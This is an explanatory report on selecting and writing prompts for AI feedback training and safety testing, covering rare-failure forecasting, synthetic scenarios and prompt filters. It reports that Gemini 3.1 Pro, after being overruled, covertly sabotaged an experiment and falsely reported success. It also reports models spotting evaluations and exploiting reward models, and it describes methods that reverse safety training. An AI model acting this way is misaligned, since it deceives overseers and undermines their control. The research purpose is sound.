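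The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The team converts each f(x) to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln f(x)), which rises with f(x). Let ψ_n be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. If the scores have what statisticians call a Gumbel tail, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a · ψ_n + b

The team estimates a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, then extends the line to larger n. In terms of the original probabilities, this means −ln f shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

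Suppose the worst prompt in 100 causes a failure once in a million responses, and the worst in 1,000 causes one once in 10,000. If f is the failure rate, −ln f has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 6.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000. That last prompt would cause a failure in about 1.7% of responses, although a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly have found no failures.

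#### Accuracy of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues mostly tested the Gumbel method on attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information from Claude 3 and 3.5 models and two base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the true probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

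These tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. A more realistic test used at least 100 responses sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method also worked without hostile users. The team had a model write 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's estimates of the worst system prompt's probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

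Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, and always drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution. Going from 1,000 prompts to 10 million would mean extrapolating by a factor of ten thousand. If users start sending new kinds of prompts, the line fitted to the old ones may no longer apply.

### Searching responses instead of prompts

Measuring f(x) by brute force takes a lot of compute when f(x) is small. Seeing about ten failures on a prompt that fails once in 100,000 responses takes a million responses, and a forecast needs many prompts. Several methods from 2026 reduce the compute needed by keeping the prompt fixed and searching for rare responses to it. They estimate f(x) for one prompt, whereas importance sampling over prompts estimates μ for all of them. The developer has to choose the prompts first, because these methods don't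 identify which ones are dangerous.

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method starts many responses to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in a failure, based on the model's internal activity and later on a harmfulness score. It then copies responses in small groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from large, ordinary groups. Each response carries a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

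For one type of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary sampling gave a failure rate of 0.25% from 10,000 responses, while Weighted Ensemble estimated 0.31% from 1,024. On a toxic-story task with a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions of Weighted Ensemble were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version guided by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from the first words of a story how it will end.

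Other methods make the model more likely to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds a vector to the model's internal activity that encourages harmful responses, then reweights the results to estimate rates for the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling for a fixed prompt and notes that the search can reveal specific ways the model can fail. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly rewrites the end of a response and tends to keep changes that make it more extreme.

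Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the effect of safety training until failures are common, measure the failure rate at that point, and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method needs the model from both before and after safety training, so outsiders could not use it on most commercial assistants.

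### Adding the failures to a feedback dataset

Kim and colleagues suggest training the model on the inputs they find, to correct specific failures without retraining it broadly, but they did not test this.

A search concentrates on whatever it finds first, so many of its prompts are near-duplicates. In the file example, all 2,500 deletion failures have the same cause, so the developer could label perhaps 100 varied examples and keep most of the budget for other failures. The developer should also include prompts where deletion is the right response, or the assistant may learn to refuse every request to delete a file.

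Each preference judgment needs two responses of different quality, which are difficult to get when a prompt almost always or almost never causes a failure. If a prompt causes a failure 95% of the time, about 90% of pairs will consist of two failures, and a person or a stronger model can write the better response. If a prompt causes a failure once in 1,000 responses, only about 0.2% of pairs will contain a failure, and the methods that search responses can supply the bad response.

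Some failures are also worth setting aside for testing, and p(x)/g(x) is worth storing with every sampled prompt, including those that caused no failure, for later estimates. Prompts like RareTrap's token strings need an extra check, because fixing a failure that no user would trigger wastes labels.

### Why a proposal ages

A proposal is specific to one model's failures. If training on the found prompts works, those failures disappear, and the proposal concentrates on prompts that the new model handles well. Suppose the developer fixes the deletion failures and reuses the skewed proposal on the new model. Only the copying failures remain, and 10,000 runs from the proposal will contain 0.26 of them on average, about a quarter of the 1 expected in a random sample of the same size.

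Results were similar for OpenAI's challenging prompts, which were drawn from earlier models' failures. Tests with these prompts detected no change in extremist content between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues found that its rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

Changing the definition of a failure can have the same effect as changing the model. Liu and colleagues tuned two importance-sampling methods to find very toxic stories, then lowered the threshold so that milder stories also counted. The tuned methods had rarely produced milder stories, so reusing their samples gave rates about 60% too low. Weighted Ensemble, which always samples from the original model, was off by 1% to 14%.

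Developers can limit the damage by starting a new search from p(x) for each major release and keeping the old prompts to check that fixed failures have not returned. They also have to update p(x) as usage changes. Williams and colleagues add that even a skewed and corrected sample will miss failures that come from a model's new abilities if past conversations never use those abilities.

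## Writing prompts for situations the logs do not contain

Developers need written prompts for abilities the assistant does not have yet, such as making payments. They can ask people to provoke failures, or have a model write prompts by working through either a list of harms or values or the document that sets out how the assistant should behave.

### Where the ideas come from

People who look for failures can follow up anything odd they notice. Lynch and colleagues invented scenarios, ran them on several models in a simulated environment, read the transcripts and revised the details. In one scenario, an AI company's agent objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing a key file with zeros and then reporting success. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and it did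 so once.

A list of harms would very likely have missed that scenario, but people also search where they expect to find something. The team developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and warns that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would affect it. The red-teamers who wrote prompts for HH-RLHF likewise kept returning to subjects such as theft and racist language.

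A list gives the designer more control. In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft method for auditing AI systems, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) crossed six kinds of deceptive behaviour with four conditions, such as a user who relies on the answer or one who starts from a false premise. A model wrote five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in total. Fogliato and colleagues suggest the same number of scenarios for each combination by default, and more for the combinations that matter most. But anything missing from the list will also be missing from the prompts.

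A governing document provides a list that reflects what the developer wants. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) identified 225 clauses to test in OpenAI's Model Spec and wrote 596 prompts for them with help from models. At least one researcher checked each prompt to confirm that it was realistic and tested its clause. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda split the Model Spec into 197 testable statements, so the number of groups depends partly on who splits the document.

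Such coverage can be broad but thin. OpenAI's set has fewer than three prompts per clause and does not yet cover agents, although Jakkli and colleagues still found failures in areas including irreversible action by agents. A shorter document can be covered more densely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test with 678 questions on the 35 articles of a constitution, about 19 for each.

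### Anthropic's "difficult advice" prompts

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude's constitution to produce the advice conversations that also improved the behaviour of agents. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. For each section, generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
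3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it to improve its quality.
5. Generate a response, with extra instructions in the system prompt that encourage Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the response to fit it better.

According to an appendix, the team began with the failure they wanted to correct, the model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interests. They asked Claude for principles in the constitution that seemed relevant to this failure, then for several types of prompt for each principle. The prompts therefore cover only the parts of the constitution relevant to that failure, and a developer with a different problem would need to run the pipeline again.

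In an example the team picked at random, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act faster. Any defence that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity needs human approval, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks what the new threshold should be. Claude declines to name a number and suggests ways to speed up approval instead.

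The team also trained models on versions of the dataset that left out one of the rewriting steps:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in agentic tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Pipeline without response rewriting (step 6) | 19% |
| Pipeline without prompt rewriting (step 4) | 2% |
| Full pipeline | about 1% |

Polishing the prompts had no measurable effect, since the difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error. Polishing the responses had a very large effect, so a developer with limited time should work on those.

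The choice of prompts may still matter despite the experiment's results. Every version kept the scenarios from step 2, which determined the problems the model was trained on. The tests also covered only three kinds of misbehaviour, so better prompts could have had benefits that the tests missed.

The guidance Claude received for improving prompts is still a useful list of common faults. User messages tended to open with "Hi there", introduce the user by name, and give much more background, in much better order, than people usually do. System prompts often began with "You are" or described abilities that the model could detect that it lacked, which led it to reject the premise. Rewriting did not remove all of these faults. The power grid message, for example, has four orderly paragraphs.

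### Value conflicts at scale

A prompt that tests one clause can miss cases where two good principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated large numbers of these conflicts to find flaws in model specifications. They used a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, rather than values from a specification, because specifications rarely go into enough detail.

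The team drew 150,000 random pairs of values. For each pair, a model wrote a question whose answer has to trade one value against the other, then two more versions in which the user strongly favours one side. In one question, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The team split the writing among three models because their styles and usual topics differed. After the team removed refusals and unfinished attempts, more than 410,000 questions remained.

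Even this many questions cover few of the possible conflicts. The team used 2.7% of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs of values from the list, although each value appeared in about 90 pairs on average. The models also refused many requests for high-risk scenarios about biology and chemistry, which left a gap. A developer should therefore count the prompts in each group after generation, since the groups with the most refusals may have the highest stakes.

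Conflicts are also hard to label. Three AI judges checked OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec and agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the document. Where the document does not settle what the assistant should do, the developer has to decide before paying for labels. Otherwise, judges will reward different behaviour in similar cases.

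### How varied synthetic prompts are

A model that writes hundreds of prompts on one subject tends to repeat itself. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found that conversations invented by a model formed several dense clusters, while a model's rewrites of real text were slightly more varied than the originals. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that models' responses were about three times as long as people's and scored 79.6 on lexical diversity, compared with 89.2 for people. The second study measured responses, but Anthropic's complaints about long, tidy user messages suggest a similar problem with prompts.

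A popular way to make generated prompts more varied is to have the model write as many different characters. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) tested this on search queries for online shops, using Distinct-2, a score that rises as a set of texts repeats fewer two-word sequences. Adding a persona changed the score by no more than 0.003. Instructions about syntax helped much more, but the effect depended on the model, and Qwen3 became more repetitive. A developer who wants varied prompts should therefore ask for fragments, run-on sentences and blunt commands as well as different kinds of user.

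Prompts can vary in wording and still describe the same few situations. Specifying the content of each item in advance helps prevent this. The records in *Privasis* (2026), a collection of invented personal records, varied much less in meaning when their type and format were not specified, even though another part of the method still encouraged diversity. Anthropic got a similar effect for one set of training documents by having Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide them into several thousand subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype. The instructions also banned common names such as Chen and Sarah.

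### Written prompts give no estimate of frequency

Writing prompts resembles quota sampling, in which survey interviewers must fill a fixed number of places in each group but can choose whom to approach. The developer can decide to have 100 payment prompts of a certain kind but cannot draw them at random, because no list of future payment requests exists. Like red-teamers' prompts, written prompts therefore have no design weight.

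Suppose the developer writes 100 payment prompts for each of four conditions and tests the assistant on them. After release, the developer learns how common each condition is:

| Condition | Failure rate on written prompts | Share of real payment requests |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and authorised | 2% | 92% |
| Unclear payee or amount | 20% | 5% |
| Approval missing | 30% | 2% |
| Payment blocked, but a workaround exists | 48% | 1% |

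The average over the written prompts is 25%, but weighting each condition by its real share gives 3.9%. Nobody knows those shares before release, so the 25% is a poor guide to how often payments will go wrong. Even the 3.9% is reliable only if the written prompts in each row are as difficult as the real ones, which weighting cannot guarantee.

The result also depends on other choices in the test. In the ASSERT audit, GPT-5.5 followed the rules on deception in 82% of conversations. The figure rose above 90% when a different model played the user, and ranged from 80% to 95% depending on which model judged the same transcripts. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take their absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not reflect importance or real-world use.

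### Prompts that look like tests

Written prompts also tend to look artificial, at least in existing test suites. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from six traditional kinds of test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% for real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% for replayed traffic. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

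Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating it in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. In the tests of coding and other skills, it never did.

An assistant trained on written prompts could learn to behave well only on prompts that look artificial. If every payment prompt in the feedback data has the same artificial style, an assistant that is careful only when it sees that style will have the same low loss as one that is careful with all payments. The developer cannot tell the two apart by using more prompts from the same generator.

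These figures do not show that written prompts make poor training data. The suites contained maths competitions and coding benchmarks, which were not written to resemble user requests. A model can also detect a difference without changing its behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The difficult advice prompts were entirely synthetic and worked well, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the agentic tests were artificial too.

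A developer could measure the effect in a situation that the logs contain, such as crises. The developer would train one copy of the model on real crisis prompts and another on the same number of written ones, with equally good responses. If the copy trained on written prompts did much worse on a separate set of real crisis prompts, written payment prompts would probably have the same weakness.

Removing every prompt that looks like a test would also be a mistake. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and the assistant has to serve those people too.

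### Checking realism

One common check is the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model picks a written conversation as more realistic than a real one. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the rate is 50%. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary automated tests won only 10% of comparisons when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and 2% with Claude Opus 4.8. They then had the testing model draft several versions of each step, revise them using feedback from the model under test, and keep the most realistic one, which raised the win rates to 26% and 7%.

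More realistic conversations also strayed further from their instructions. The problem was worst with GPT-5.5, which took the scenario's purpose into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A prompt about a missing approval could easily become one about a routine payment. The developer should therefore check after the last rewrite which group a prompt belongs to. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a strict version of this check for value conflicts. AI judges name the main value on each side of a scenario, and the team discards the scenario if either value doesn't match the pair used to generate it.

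Starting from a real conversation seems to work better than repairing an invented one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had a model write the rest. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. The win rate was 42% for the continued sessions, 43% for the original sessions, and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. The comparison used 90 continuations of only ten sessions, so it covers few kinds of work.

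The same approach could supply payment prompts. A developer could take a real conversation about an unpaid invoice, add the payment tool to its tool definitions, and write the user's next message. The developer would also have to remove any earlier turn in which the assistant says it cannot make payments.

For agentic prompts, the results returned by tools also need to be realistic. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate tools and another guess which of two runs was real. The second model initially mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

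A realistic prompt can describe a rare situation. A scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) accepts rare situations if they are plausible, but marks down tool results that contain suspiciously convenient information. To score many prompts with less human work, a developer can combine model and human ratings. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing agents, a model rated 200 scenarios for feasibility and plausibility, and people rated 40.

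### Removing near-duplicates

Zhang and colleagues removed near-duplicates by running greedy k-center selection on prompt embeddings. The method starts with a random prompt, then repeatedly adds the prompt furthest from all those already chosen. It stops when every remaining prompt is within a set distance of a chosen one.

With a distance of 0.4, this kept about 300,000 of their questions. Two prompts at that distance can still be similar. In the team's example, both users are considering a job at a startup with 70- to 80-hour weeks, have a child who wants a parent to coach soccer, and had a father who was always at work. The team considers such questions different enough that models may respond differently, which suits a search for inconsistencies. A developer paying $25 per label might prefer to keep only one of the two. The right distance also depends on the embedding model, so it is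 best to read some pairs at several distances before choosing.

### A quota grid for irreversible actions

The invented log contains 1,000 agent tasks with irreversible actions, and the developer already labels all of them under the harm-weighted allocation. To find what is missing, the developer sorts them by type of action and by the four conditions from the payment example. A prompt includes earlier tool results, so a "blocked" prompt can end with a tool's error message. A prompt that meets several conditions goes in the rightmost column that applies.

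The developer wants at least 60 prompts in each cell. By the 3/p rule, that gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 in 20 of the prompts a generator would write for the cell. Payments get 100 per cell because no real examples exist. Each cell below shows the number in the log plus the number to write:

| Action | Clear and authorised | Unclear target | Approval missing | Blocked, but a workaround exists |
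|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files or records | 310 + 0 | 64 + 0 | 22 + 38 | 9 + 51 |
| Send messages outside the company | 290 + 0 | 41 + 19 | 15 + 45 | 4 + 56 |
| Change access permissions | 190 + 0 | 30 + 30 | 18 + 42 | 7 + 53 |
| Make payments | 0 + 100 | 0 + 100 | 0 + 100 | 0 + 100 |

That makes 734 prompts to write. If all labels cost the same, the developer could take them from the 5,586 set aside for professional advice. At $25 each, the prompts would cost $18,350, so a developer with a total budget of $20,000 might fill only the payment cells or lower the quotas.

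As with file deletions, the assistant also needs prompts where it should go ahead, and the first column supplies them.

Within a cell, the developer can branch as Anthropic does, for example by choosing ten settings and writing ten prompts for each. In a cell for payments with an unclear target, one setting might be a small building firm whose owner types "pay Henrik the usual". The contact list has two Henriks, and the last three payments to each were for different amounts.

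Many drafts will fail the checks. If 75% belong to their cell, 80% of those are realistic enough, and 85% of the realistic ones are not near-duplicates, then 51% pass, and the developer needs about 1,440 drafts. The pass rate may be much lower in some cells, so the developer should keep writing drafts until each cell's quota is full.

The dataset should record which prompts are written and which cell each belongs to. Only the 1,000 prompts from the log, which have a design weight of 1, can contribute to estimates of failure rates; the 734 written prompts are excluded. Once customers start making payments, the developer can draw a random sample of their requests, replace the least realistic written prompts, and add cells for situations nobody had thought of.

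## Selecting prompts by their expected training value

A quota sets how many prompts of each kind people judge, but not which ones. For example, the harm-weighted allocation assigns 5,586 labels to professional advice, and the invented log contains 294,000 requests for it. The developer could choose among these requests at random. Many machine-learning researchers try to do better by estimating how much each prompt would improve the model and using the prompts with the highest estimates. They call this active learning when they select the prompts before people label them. Filtering prompts that people have already judged can improve training, but it doesn't reduce the amount of labelling needed.

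### Four criteria

The first criterion is the reward model's uncertainty. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists the features of response y to prompt x, and θ contains their weights. A language model's last layer can supply the features. Comparing responses A and B then gives information only about the features in which they differ, z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B). The uncertainty about this comparison is

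b(x) = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z), where V = λI + Σ z_s z_sᵀ, with the sum running over the comparisons labelled so far

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and people have labelled 99 comparisons in which the responses differed by one unit of the first feature. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for another such comparison, and 1 for a comparison in which the responses differ by one unit of the second feature. A simpler measure is entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over several sampled responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives response y. *CoAct* (2026) describes another variant that selects the comparisons whose outcome the model predicts with the least confidence.

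Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a second criterion, which measures how strongly a reward model distinguishes between the assistant's own responses. For n responses to one prompt,

PVar(x) = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (p_ij − 1/2)², with the sum running over all ordered pairs i ≠ j

where p_ij is the probability that response i beats response j. If all five responses to a prompt have equal scores, the variance is 0. If two of them score 3 points above the other three, it is 0.12. Guo and colleagues proved that a prompt's gradient in direct preference optimisation (DPO) can be no larger than a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. A prompt with almost no variance therefore has little effect on training. The bound does not guarantee that a prompt with high variance has a large effect, or a good one.

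The third criterion is the reward gap, r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected). The fourth is difficulty, which Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measure by the average score of N responses:

D(x) = (1/N) · Σ r(x, y_j), with the sum running over the N responses

A low average means a hard prompt. Ten responses were enough for a stable ranking.

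### A case where random sampling fails

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, constructed a case in which random sampling almost always leaves a large error. There are N prompts and T labels, with T much smaller than N. Every prompt has the same two possible responses, A and B, and A is always better. On N − 1 of the prompts, the features of A and B differ by z = (1, 0). On the one odd prompt, they differ by z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are θ* = α · (1/2, √3/2), which gives A a lead of α/2 on every prompt. The proof has five steps:

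1. T random draws all miss the odd prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
2. A labeller prefers A with probability σ(α/2). Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1), which makes this probability 1 − 1/N. All T labels then favour A with probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
3. If both of these happen, the labels contain no information about the second feature. Among weights no longer than θ*, the best fit is (α, 0).
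4. On the odd prompt, these weights put A behind B by α/2. The learner chooses B and loses α/2 in true score.
5. The probability of both events is (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N.

For a log of 10,000,000 prompts and 20,000 labels, that probability is at least 99.6%, and the reward model scores the wrong response about 16 points higher than the right one.

Das and colleagues' algorithm, APO, calculates b(x) for every prompt, labels the prompt with the highest value, updates V and repeats. In this example, with λ = 1, labelling one ordinary prompt lowers the uncertainty to 0.71 for all the ordinary prompts but only to 0.94 for the odd one, so APO labels the odd prompt first or second. One correct label for each kind of prompt is enough to recover θ* exactly.

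The construction assumes that the odd prompt looks unusual in features the learner already has, but a request that leads an agent to delete the wrong folder may look like any other. It also assumes that the ordinary prompts teach a lesson that is wrong for the odd one, though in practice training often carries over in useful ways. Finally, it measures error as the largest error on any single prompt, which suits high-stakes prompts. Averaged over all 10,000,000 prompts, the loss of 16 points would be less than 0.000002 points.

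Das and colleagues also proved that APO's largest error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. But their bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the true weights, and in the example above this factor makes the bound too loose to be useful at 20,000 labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees mostly cover the worst case and do not adapt to the difficulty of a particular problem. Liu, Shi and Sun add that researchers have not fully studied how good the underlying approximations are for deep networks.

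APO beat random selection in small experiments. On film reviews, a GPT-2 reward model trained on 5% of the data, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On HH-RLHF, an assistant trained with APO beat one trained on random prompts in 60% of comparisons. However, the team had made the HH-RLHF pool harder than the original data, with nearly tied responses making up 56% of it instead of 43%, and they expected random sampling to do badly under those conditions.

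*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results. It tested a method that selects prompts by entropy and then keeps the response pairs with the largest predicted margin. Across models with up to 7 billion parameters, this method had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had a higher win rate for all three models tested, including 85% against 66% for Qwen3-1.7B. Active selection did prevent some collapses. For example, when a small Gemma model was trained with a weaker judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points over three runs with random selection, but did not change with active selection. The study tested only one method of active selection.

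### Results on general benchmarks

Filters based on the model's responses have produced larger gains. *R.I.P.* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started with 20,000 WildChat prompts and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each. A reward model then picked the best and worst response to each prompt. The filter, called RIP, kept a prompt only if its worst response was above the median for worst responses in both score and length, and the score gap between its best and worst responses was below the median gap. That left 4,538 prompts.

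The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The training methods differ, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Study | Prompts selected | Alternative | Win rate with the alternative | Win rate with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Half with the highest preference variance | A random half | 34.9% | 36.2% |
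| Yu and colleagues | 4,538 that passed RIP | All 20,000 | 48.4% | 57.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Easiest 70% | All prompts | 34.4% | 36.9% |

RIP's gain is by far the largest, and it also appeared on two other benchmarks and with a 70-billion-parameter model. On HelpSteer2, filtering out half of the prompts raised the win rate from 25.2% to 34.6%. People had already rated the responses to every prompt in that dataset, so RIP reduced training time but not the amount of human labeling.

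Selecting prompts by preference variance produced gains of 0.2 to 3.4 points across two models and two datasets. Guo and colleagues also trained on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance and got a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human. They give no result for a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of prompts.

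Xiao and colleagues compared the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback with an equal number of easier prompts. Training on the hard prompts raised one model's win rate from 18.1% to 24.2%, while training on the easier ones raised it to 29.5%. A stronger model learned almost equally well from both sets, with win rates of 34.3% and 34.8%. The best share of prompts to remove therefore depends on the model, and they suggest tuning it on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2. Tuning on AlpacaEval 2 may overstate the gain shown in the table, since the same filter gained only 0.6 points on Arena-Hard, the other benchmark they used.

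In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found the reverse, that hard prompts were the useful ones. They added five million new prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5, meaning that the reward model scored the assistant's answer above a reference answer. People checked these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that exploited the reward model. Their method, Pre-PPO, keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores. It raised a large model's overall test score from 34.0 to 35.1, and keeping 20% or 50% instead made results worse. Pre-PPO chooses prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, so it needs no new human labels.

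The two studies probably disagree because a low score means different things in each. Xiao and colleagues average the scores of the assistant's own answers, so a low score suggests that the assistant cannot yet produce a good answer to learn from. Pre-PPO measures the score relative to a reference, so a low score suggests that the assistant has not found a way to exploit the reward model. The ByteDance models were also larger, at about 25 and 150 billion parameters.

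### Choosing responses for every prompt

A developer can also keep every prompt and choose which of its responses to compare. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open models answer each prompt. A reward model estimated every answer's score and its own uncertainty, a selection rule picked two answers, and an AI judge labelled the pair. The next table gives the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks after DPO, and the gain in reward model accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

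| Rule for choosing the pair | Assistant | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Largest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large quality gap, with random exploration (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Selecting by uncertainty alone was worse than random selection for the assistant, and its advantage for the reward model was within the noise. Pairs of answers with a large quality gap worked best, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat 60,000 random pairs. This is compatible with RIP's preference for small gaps, because Melikidze and colleagues compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, while RIP compares different prompts. RIP takes a wide spread in one model's answers as a sign that the prompt is unclear.

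Their method chooses better response pairs and leaves the selection of prompts to future work. This makes it attractive for rare situations, because choosing better pairs cannot reduce coverage. It could also help with prompts on which the assistant almost always succeeds or fails, because 30 different models are more likely than the assistant alone to supply both a good and a bad response.

### What the filters remove

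The benchmarks in these studies measure average quality. If AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions had the same mix as the invented log, they would contain on average 0.4 crises and 0.08 agent tasks with irreversible actions. A filter could therefore make the assistant worse at both without visibly changing the score.

RIP's filtering reduced the share of unsafe prompts from 12.27% to 0.00%. Yu and colleagues classed a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 or Llama-3.1-405B refused it on safety grounds in any of three attempts. The length rule alone reduced the share to 0.02%, because the worst response to a harmful request is usually a short refusal. This is a concern because a short response is often the right one when the stakes are high. For example, an agent that stops because an approval is missing may need only two sentences to say so, and the length rule would probably remove many prompts that call for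 such a response.

The filter also tends to remove ambiguous prompts, even when the ambiguity is deliberate. For example, "Pay Henrik the usual" is ambiguous so that the assistant learns to ask which Henrik the user means. Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering could improve safety, but they leave safety evaluations to future work.

Preference variance treats harmful requests differently. Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a valuable prompt, because responses to it range from full compliance to refusal. But this criterion can miss rare failures. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 responses to some prompt, five sampled responses will all be good 99.5% of the time, and the prompt may seem to have no training value. Variance is also close to zero when the assistant makes the same mistake every time.

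A difficulty filter that removes the hardest 30% of all prompts could also remove a disproportionate share of the agent tasks, because the assistant in the invented log fails on 20% of agent tasks but only 1% of ordinary requests. All three criteria also rely on a reward model, which may be least accurate in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's reward model, for example, was inaccurate when scoring agents' behaviour in ethical dilemmas.

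### How much of the discarded material is noise?

Defenders of these filters can reply that many discarded prompts would teach the assistant nothing. WildChat contains fragments of film scripts, stories and code with no clear request. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B rate the prompts, and counted a prompt as low-quality if both models gave it one of the two worst ratings on a five-point scale. RIP reduced the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 8.9%.

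Xiao and colleagues' failed experiments also support the reply. They tried to make hard prompts more useful by training on easier prompts first, choosing the best of 20 responses instead of 5, and taking the preferred responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. None of these clearly improved on ordinary training, but removing hard prompts did.

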